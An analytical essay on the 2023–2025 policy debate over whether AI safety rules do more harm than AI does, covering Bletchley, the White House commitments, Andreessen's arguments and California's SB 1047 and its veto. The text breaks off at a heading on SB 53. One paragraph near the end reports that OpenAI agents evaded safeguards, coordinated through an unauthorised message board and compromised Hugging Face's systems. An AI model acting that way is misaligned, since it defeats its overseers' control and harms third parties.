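# The claim that AI caution is the greater danger, in government policy from 2023 to 2025

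## What the claim says and which policies it answered

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where representatives of 28 countries and the European Union discussed the dangers of the most capable AI systems. When governments met in Paris for a successor summit in February 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance (2025), began by saying, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," and added, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity."

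Between 2023 and 2025, the leaders of several governments began to argue that rules meant to make AI safe reduce a country's growth, jobs and standing, and perhaps harm it more than AI would. Investors and free-market writers had argued this for years. The argument has a weaker and a stronger form.

The weaker form, the cost claim, is that a safety rule will reduce innovation, investment or jobs. Someone can believe this and still support the rule, as people accept the price of fire doors. The week before the Bletchley summit, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it had a presumption to encourage innovation, "not stifle it". In the same speech he announced a public institute to test AI models for danger. Sunak's concern about the effects of early legislation led him to start with testing, but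 he did not use it as a reason to ignore the risk.

The stronger form, the greater-danger claim, is that caution about AI threatens a country more than AI itself does. Marc Andreessen (2023), co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made it in a June essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance," he wrote (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2023), and he concluded that the West should not let panic limit AI's development. His ranking depends partly on the premise that AI itself poses almost no danger. He argued that AI is not alive and has no goals, so it will not want to kill anyone.

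Legislators can address the cost claim by improving a rule, but the greater-danger claim is an objection to having the rule at all. Suppose a law makes every AI developer file a safety report, and a startup shows that it cannot afford the lawyers. Legislators can reduce the burden by exempting small firms, shortening the form or delaying the start date. These changes would not satisfy a critic who thinks that slowing AI will let China dominate the century, because that critic most wants the largest developers to move as fast as possible.

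An estimate of a rule's costs will support the cost claim. The greater-danger claim also requires an estimate of the harm from AI and a reason to think it is smaller than the harm from caution. A particular safety rule could be useless even if AI is very dangerous, so a legislator can judge a single bill by comparing the rule's costs with the harm it would prevent, without estimating the total harm from AI or from caution.

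A single sentence from a politician often fits either form. Five questions help to sort one use of the claim from another:

1. What loss does the speaker name?
2. Who would bear it?
3. Does the speaker rank that loss above the harm AI might do?
4. What motive does the speaker ascribe to the people who want caution?
5. What legal act followed?

The difference between the two claims is the ranking. Motive belongs on the list because a government can dismiss warnings without answering them if it thinks the people giving them are hysterical or stand to profit.

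### The safety policy of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. No leader from Meta signed. The statement did not propose a law or estimate the probability of extinction.

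Sunak still quoted it in full in his October speech, then told the public that nobody needed to lose sleep over extinction "right now". He argued that leaders had to act because the consequences would be so serious, even though the risk might be unlikely and some experts thought it would never arise. He added that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected the same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that this was too bleak and overlooked years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its risks.

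In the United States the first policy took the form of promises. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records, they undertook to

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
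- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- guard the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained system;
- let outsiders report security flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- publish what their systems can and cannot do;
- study harms such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed the voluntary commitments in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". In October the president issued Executive Order 14110, a written instruction to federal agencies.

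The July 2023 version of the promises covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market, and it set no penalty for breaking a promise. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. They split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

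A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A firm may have good reason not to disclose its defences against theft, but the White House had created no way to check, so an outsider could not tell whether a firm was keeping its defences private or neglecting them. This part of the 2023 policy put little burden on industry.

The governments at Bletchley also warned of severe harm but took on few obligations. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they wrote that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Both China and the United States signed. The signatories resolved to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, develop risk-based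 policies at home, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They set no deadlines for national laws and no sanctions. They also agreed that governments should consider the value of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so the main safety text of 2023 already included the worry behind the claim that caution is the greater danger.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French firm Mistral, to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. The countries at the summit also backed a scientific report, chaired by Bengio, on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

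Several participants said the voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Someone suggested that in certain circumstances "models must be proven to be safe before they are deployed" and presumed dangerous until then. Participants left these ideas for later meetings.

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, answered the claim that caution slows innovation in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She and Biden rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, according to the White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*. This was a statement of intent, and evidence is still needed to determine whether a given rule slows innovation.

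### Precaution against permissionless innovation

The suggestion to treat a model as dangerous until its maker proves otherwise is a strict version of the precautionary principle, the rule that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. The best-known case against applying that principle to digital technology comes from Adam Thierer, for many years a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. In *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014, Thierer asks whether innovators should have to get officials' approval before releasing something new or be free to release it by default, which he calls permissionless innovation. He argues that requiring approval leads to fewer services, higher prices and slower growth, and so poses a "serious threat" to long-run prosperity.

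Thierer applies the argument to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft posted on the group blog Technology Liberation Front. He argues that the harm from blocking a useful product goes unseen because the people it would have helped never find out, whereas approving a harmful product leaves visible victims. He also argues that precaution can leave a technology less safe than it would have become, because engineers learn by trying things, failing and correcting the fault, and a rule that forbids the trial prevents that learning. Rules that officials write in advance, he adds, will miss harms that nobody foresaw. He would rather rely on remedies that come after the event, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

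This argument is probably right for most software, but it depends on people surviving the failure and being able to correct it. Thierer recognizes this, and in the 2022 draft he accepts the strictest precaution where harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", giving autonomous weapons as an example. In a later interview, the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, the list is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, *and* catastrophic" (emphasis added).

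A good deal of the frontier AI dispute depends on whether the conditions in Thierer's test are joined by "or" or "and", though one should not read too much into a conjunction in a spoken interview. The harm that the 2023 signatories feared would be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody has shown it to be highly probable or immediate. Thierer's own test might therefore allow precaution for the most capable models if the word is "or", but not if it is "and".

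He also defines the precautionary principle more strongly than does the text he cites for it, the Wingspread Statement. He writes that under precaution, society may hold back an innovation until its creators prove that it will cause no "theoretical harms". Academics drew up the statement at a conference in Wisconsin in 1998, and it calls only for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established". A duty to test a model and publish the results would satisfy that wording without banning anything. Most of what governments agreed in 2023 was precaution of this mild sort. In their 2021 white paper, *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Rosner and Bakir complained that some policymakers in Washington and London were equating precaution with Luddism to advance a libertarian agenda.

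By then the dispute had already reached the White House. In January 2020 the first Trump administration issued ten principles for federal agencies on regulating AI, including a requirement to weigh costs and benefits before imposing any rule. The later change in policy was partly a return to this approach. In The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?*, Abigail Slater, then an executive at Fox Corporation, called the principles a "clear win" for permissionless innovation and thought competition with China had influenced the officials.

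The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* described the Paris speech in the same two terms and praised it as a rejection of precaution. Neither term appears in the passages it quotes from Vance. The ideas are plainly similar, but an ally's reading does not show that Vance took them from Thierer.

Legal scholars still disagree. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) restates Thierer's complaint that lawmakers legislate out of fear. It also cites an opposing view from Anu Bradford, who in 2024 called the trade-off between digital regulation and innovation a "false choice", the phrase Harris had used in London.

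### Andreessen's manifesto and the Little Tech agenda

Thierer's argument is about defaults and allows exceptions, while Andreessen turned a similar argument into a moral accusation. While at Mercatus, Thierer appeared on the podcast of Andreessen's firm, a16z, to discuss permissionless innovation and "technopanic" cycles. The appearance shows only that Thierer had contact with the firm, and he is not among the dozens of "patron saints" listed at the end of Andreessen's manifesto.

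Andreessen said he wrote his June 2023 essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the essay divides people worried about AI into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who take advantage of the alarm. The second label has some support, since the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, though a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to benefit. The label fits much less well for the professors of pandemics and nuclear technology who also signed.

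*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, set out the larger case. Andreessen argues that growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He argues that slowing inventors mostly hurts everyone else, because inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create and the other 98% goes to society, a figure he takes from the economist William Nordhaus. He also argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder". Finally, he argues that military and economic strength come from technological strength, and that technologically weak democracies "lose to their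 autocratic rivals".

This is the strongest form of the greater-danger claim, but its argument about lives is incomplete. Delaying AI would allow deaths that it would have prevented, but it would also postpone any deaths that AI would cause and give people time to avoid them. Andreessen gives no numbers to show which effect is larger. The Nordhaus figure has a similar limit, because it covers who receives the benefits of an invention but not who suffers the damage. If people other than the developers also bear most of the damage, developers have too little reason to be careful, which is a standard argument for regulation.

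Andreessen names the precautionary principle as an enemy and calls it "deeply immoral". He claims, without giving a source, that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for a "mass demoralization campaign". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) replied that the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was then showing what happens when a company ignores risk management in pursuit of growth. The FTX case is evidence about financial controls, but it is little evidence of how dangerous AI is.

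Nine months later, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned the argument into a political programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, they wrote that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat" to technology startups, which they call "Little Tech". Their main charge is regulatory capture, in which established firms obtain rules that favour them and that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. They argue that American power rests on technology, the economy and the military, which strengthen one another, and that startups lead in technology, so a bias against startups threatens the whole country. The essay mentions AI only in passing, as an industry that regulators are starting to treat as they treated blockchain, and as a means of rebuilding American manufacturing and defence. Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support politicians of either party who backed startups and to oppose those who did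 not.

Andreessen and Horowitz rank bad policy as the greatest threat *to startups*. They do not compare it with harm from AI, which the agenda does not discuss, so despite the patriotic language, theirs is a claim about the costs of policy, with very high stakes. Much of their argument would be weaker against a rule that exempted small developers, though such an exemption would not address the manifesto's objections. Their evidence is also thin. They cite productivity growth lower than before the 1970s, but that slowdown began decades before any AI rule.

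Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, looked instead at the firm's political spending. Since announcing its entry into politics in December 2023, the firm had given nearly $50 million to political action committees, most of it to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main campaign vehicle. A venture capital firm gains when the startups it owns face fewer rules. That interest is relevant, but it does not settle whether large firms use regulation to keep small ones out. Vance made that charge in Paris, where he said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". His wording is close to the agenda's, but the complaint is much older than either text, so the similarity does not show where he got it.

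## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, and the law signed a year later

When Andreessen and Horowitz published their agenda in July 2024, California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, a bill that would have turned some of the 2023 promises into law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it in February. According to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, supporters said its requirements resembled the safeguards that leading AI companies had accepted at the White House. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. A year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener.

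Opponents of SB 1047 made their predictions in letters, public statements and one economic study. Some opponents wrote before the last amendments, so their predictions were about an earlier version of the bill.

### What the final bill required

The bill would have applied to anyone who developed a "covered model". Until 2027, this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A legal trigger based on the number of operations used in training is called a compute threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, would also have counted as a developer if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the operation counts every year. Only the legislature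 could have changed the dollar figures, apart from adjustments for inflation. These details come from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text after the August amendments.

In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the bill's threshold. As far as the committee knew, the bill covered no existing model.

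The duties concerned "critical harm", which had a high threshold. It included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

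Before training a covered model, a developer had to

- protect it against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut down the training, and every copy under the developer's control, promptly;
- write a safety and security protocol that set out tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown;
- put senior staff in charge of the protocol and publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

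Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of any such model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance each year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the state's attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that ran very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

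The bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model just above the $100 million floor, those penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. A court could also have awarded damages. It would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care by considering the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of rivals with similar models.

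Under the bill, employees could report to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their company had broken no law. The bill barred retaliation against them and gave the same protection to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the legislature later funded it.

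Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, summed up most of the safeguards as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it." That describes the protocol fairly but leaves out the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which could have blocked a product that had cost more than $100 million to train.

### The August amendments and the votes

Wiener softened the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and most of the changes on the list met complaints from industry:

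- The attorney general could seek civil penalties from developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.
- Company officers no longer certified compliance under penalty of perjury.
- A planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, disappeared, and the Government Operations Agency took over its main tasks.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance".
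- People who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties at all.
- Developers could settle on specific tests before release, when they knew more about the model, instead of before training.

One change made the bill more demanding by requiring developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent to the regulator.

According to a Brookings analysis, the move to reasonable care probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, since courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years. The analysis also cites some wild attacks on the earlier text, including a claim that the state could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Critics had based that claim on the perjury clause, which Wiener removed before the final votes.

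The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the amended version the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Press releases from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener give slightly different figures, 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Late vote changes could explain the difference, though the Journal notes one on another bill that day but none on SB 1047. The Senate had passed a stricter version by 32 to 1 in May, so opposition grew even as the bill became milder.

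### The prediction that companies would leave

On 21 August, six days after the amendments, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Kwon gave no figures, but he cited Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from San Jose and the most senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. In a letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee (2024), Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". As evidence, she noted that Meta had recently decided not to release an advanced model in Europe because of European rules.

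Wiener called the threat of departures a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported, because the bill applied to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. This is a good answer to the prediction about relocation, since a company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would have paid for the move and still had the same duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers. It is a weaker answer to Lofgren's other worry. Meta had kept a product out of Europe without leaving, and a developer could have done the same in California, which would have hurt the state's users more than its engineers.

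The Assembly committee answered the complaint about burden by calling the bill's requirements "not onerous." It reasoned that they applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power, that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers said they were already doing, and that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. The committee was judging the June draft, which was stricter than the final bill, so its finding is more persuasive for the final bill. But it was defending a bill that it then approved 8–0, and neither the committee nor OpenAI estimated the cost of compliance.

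Kwon's August 2024 letter dealt at greater length with who should write the rules. OpenAI wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to regulate frontier models. Kwon argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. He also argued that a single federal framework would help the country keep its lead over China. He praised President Biden's "landmark Executive Order", number 14110, which President Trump revoked five months later, and said OpenAI had endorsed a bill in Congress to support the new US AI Safety Institute.

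SB 1047's drafters had tried to make it compatible with federal policy. The bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and it required the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with those of the federal institute. These provisions would have reduced conflict between state and federal rules, but they could not have stopped other states from passing different laws, the "patchwork" that Kwon also warned of.

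Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". She said on 16 August that California should help "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", as quoted in CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. Her argument resembles the charge of regulatory capture in the Little Tech agenda. But Meta and OpenAI, two of the large developers that the bill would supposedly have favoured, opposed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters.

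Anthropic gave the bill cautious support after the amendments, many of which followed its suggestions, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, also backed the bill, as did Hinton and Bengio. The support of two firms that the bill might have covered counts against the idea that no frontier developer could operate under it, though it does not show that complying would have been cheap.

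The California Chamber of Commerce and thirteen other business groups came closest to claiming that AI caution is the greater danger. In a letter to Newsom on 6 September, they argued that SB 1047 could leave California more vulnerable to global threats (CalChamber, 2024). They wrote that the bill would weaken Californian companies and so help other countries dominate AI, including countries that might follow no such rules. They added that it would keep businesses from building the technology that could protect people from dangerous models made elsewhere.

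According to this argument, the safety rule is itself a source of danger. The groups opposed this one bill but were open to other forms of caution. The Chamber agreed that efforts to promote AI safety were "critical", and it offered to support a Californian order or bill the following year that built on federal standards.

### The Encina study

The Chamber also promoted a study by the consultancy Encina Advisors, *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (12 August 2024), which concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would shut down or leave the state if the bill became law.

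Most of the study consists of published figures on how much California had to lose. The state was home to 32 of the 50 companies on a Forbes list of the most promising private AI firms. Startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 2023, 52.6% of the world total. One industry category accounted for 111,259 jobs in California, $24.0 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax.

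None of these figures measures how many companies would leave, and Encina gave no estimate, writing that the potential loss was difficult to quantify. It did not survey firms, estimate the cost of compliance or examine what companies had done after an earlier law. It argued that the bill would create legal uncertainty, assumed that this would drive companies out, and then described the size of the industry. The study is therefore evidence of what a large exodus would cost California, but it gives almost no reason to expect one.

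The figures are imperfect even as a measure of the stakes. The industry category covers research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, excluding nanotechnology and biotechnology, so it includes many people who do not work on AI. Encina also reported that the state's revenue from capital gains taxes had risen from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase", when the increase was about 132%. The Chamber repeated the mistake in its summary. In its letter to Newsom, the Chamber put the risk to future tax revenue in the "tens of millions of dollars", far below the sums in the study.

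Encina took its main reasons for uncertainty from a question-and-answer page by Andreessen Horowitz. One was that a startup could not tell whether the $100 million included salaries and data. The text of the bill largely resolves this, because it counts only the price of computing power. Another was that more startups would cross the compute threshold as computing power grew. But a model also had to exceed the cost threshold, so as computing became cheaper, a model of a given size would eventually have fallen outside the bill. The Assembly committee had noticed this in June and worried that dangerous models might escape regulation.

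The study also suggested that companies might prefer other US states to foreign countries because moving there would cost less. Wiener said such a move would not have freed them from the bill. Encina finished the study three days before the August amendments, so it could not account for the narrower penalties or the new protection for small fine-tuning projects.

### The effect on open-source models

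Opponents argued that SB 1047 would end the practice of publishing the weights of the most capable models, which lets anyone download, run and alter them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote on 6 August that the bill would harm universities, the public sector and "little tech", but that large companies would cope. CalChamber reported that she objected especially to the shutdown requirement, arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could switch off. Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement with similar concerns.

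The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model under their own control, so Meta would not have needed a remote switch for a copy on a student's laptop. The Assembly committee had given the same assurance in June, but the Chamber repeated the complaint about "kill switches" in September.

The objection about liability was much stronger. After a company publishes a model with safeguards, a stranger could remove them with a little extra training and use the model in an attack. Lofgren argued that companies would stop publishing models if they were liable for such misuse, and that small firms would then lose access to systems they could never afford to build. The Chamber compared the rule to holding an engine maker responsible for every car that someone might later build around its engine. Mark Surman of Mozilla, which supported AI regulation in general,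 told Roll Call that the bill made the first creator responsible for the whole chain of innovation.

The June draft left the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across all fine-tuning below that threshold. OpenAI had said that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. On those numbers, another party could begin to change a model's behavior with about one 65-millionth as much text as went into its training.

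The August amendments helped developers by requiring reasonable care, which is less than a guarantee. A developer was also liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin explained that a developer would not be responsible if the attacker could have built an equally dangerous model just as easily without it. A company that published a very capable model still took a legal risk. It could not recall the weights, and a court might later decide that publishing them had been unreasonable because the safeguards were so easy to remove.

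In the Californian debate, the open-source argument is the best-supported version of the claim that caution does harm. Its supporters named a specific practice, showed how the bill could discourage it and identified who would lose. Whether that loss was worth accepting depends on how dangerous an openly released model would be. Lofgren recognised this but thought the evidence so far did not justify the restriction. She cited a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open models and not yet restrict them.

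### Whether the law came too early

Many opponents accepted that AI might one day need rules of this sort and argued that 2024 was too soon. The Chamber complained that the bill regulated a technology that did not yet exist "for threats that in no way appear to be imminent". Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy. Developers had no standard tests for determining with confidence whether a model might cause critical harm, she argued, and the bill relied on federal guidance that nobody had yet written. She preferred to address harms people were already suffering, such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

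The Chamber was right that the bill covered no known model, but this weakens its prediction of economic damage. A rule that applies to no one costs companies little at first. It could drive them away early only if they expected to train a covered model soon, and companies that expected this would have a weak case for calling such models a distant prospect.

Lofgren's point about testing is harder to answer. If nobody knows how to measure a danger, a duty to measure it may produce paperwork but little safety. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, called the result "security theater" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). He argued that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

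The final bill partly addressed this objection. It required developers to "consider" federal guidance, so a lack of guidance would not in itself have put them in breach. It let each company design its own tests and judged the company partly against its rivals, so the standard could have risen as the science improved. Anthropic thought strict early legislation might be premature but valued the pressure on companies to invest in safety research, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). A duty to plan and test can help create the knowledge that Lofgren said was missing.

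California could address both present and future harms from AI. Around the time he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, including laws on election deepfakes and performers' digital likenesses.

Delaying regulation also carries risk when the harm could be catastrophic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that governments work slowly, AI capabilities are hard to predict and models spread quickly. A government that waited for concrete harm would therefore "almost certainly" regulate too late. A later analysis by the committee quoted a more balanced warning that early measures might prove useless or unnecessary, but that after a sudden leap in capabilities it might be impossible to reduce the risk at all.

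By the autumn of 2026 the threats looked less remote. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, cites reports that OpenAI agents had evaded safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 1047's reporting rule addressed this kind of event, though it fell far short of a critical harm as the bill defined it. Developers would have had 72 hours to report autonomous behaviour that no user had asked for, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

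The prematurity argument is therefore strongest against detailed technical standards and penalties for failing tests that have not been developed yet. It is weak against duties to write a plan, publish it and report incidents, because these are useful even when little is known. SB 1047 contained these duties as well as a ban that depended on a judgement of risk, so a legislator could reasonably have accepted the duties and postponed the ban.

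### What Newsom's veto message said

On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development and said that signing the wrong bills over several years could seriously damage the state's competitiveness. He also spoke of a duty to address the more extreme concerns about AI, which he said many of its strongest promoters shared.

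Competitiveness is less prominent in the veto message. After describing the bill, Newsom wrote that California was home to "32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies". The same number appears in the Encina study, where it comes from the Forbes list of private startups and so excludes public companies such as Google and Nvidia. The Chamber's letter had put the figure at 35. Newsom did not go on to predict that companies would leave. His next sentences were about his responsibility to regulate the industry.

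His main objection was that the bill used size as a measure of danger. SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, he argued, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous or more so. He said the bill might give the public "a false sense of security" and curtail innovation. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.

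The first complaint has some merit. The Assembly committee had accepted that a model below the threshold might one day be dangerous and that one above it might prove harmless. The bill allowed the state to update the operation count, but a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the bill until the legislature lowered the $100 million floor. That is a reason to widen the bill, however, and the veto left both small and large models without these rules. Wiener made a similar point in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, complaining that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that Newsom's office could have raised its concerns while there was time to amend the text.

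Newsom's complaint about basic functions applies less well to SB 1047. A model that mostly drafts emails could also help someone make a weapon, if it can supply the necessary information and the person asks. For the harms in the bill, a model's capabilities matter more than the setting in which a company sells it. Newsom's test is better suited to harms such as unfair hiring decisions, where the danger comes from a particular use.

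Newsom then rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he called for safety protocols and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought California had no role in national security risks. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, which was nearly the opposite of what OpenAI had asked for. He did accept a version of the prematurity argument, since he wanted any framework to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

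The veto therefore adopted the claim that caution has a downside, which Newsom identified as a loss of innovation and, at Dreamforce, of California's lead. He never said this loss would be worse than the harm AI might do, and he called the bill "well-intentioned". Some of his allies on the issue were harsher about motives. Ng, who celebrated the veto and listed Andreessen among the people who had influenced the outcome, wrote that some groups had an incentive to use "science fiction narratives" about superintelligence to advance their agendas.

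It is less clear how much the cost claim influenced Newsom himself. The *Los Angeles Times* noted his long friendships with technology executives and their large donations to his campaigns. Those ties may suggest that he was protecting the industry, but they do not prove it, and he had signed other laws that technology groups opposed. The bill he signed a year later is better evidence of his reasoning.

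### SB 53 and what has happened since

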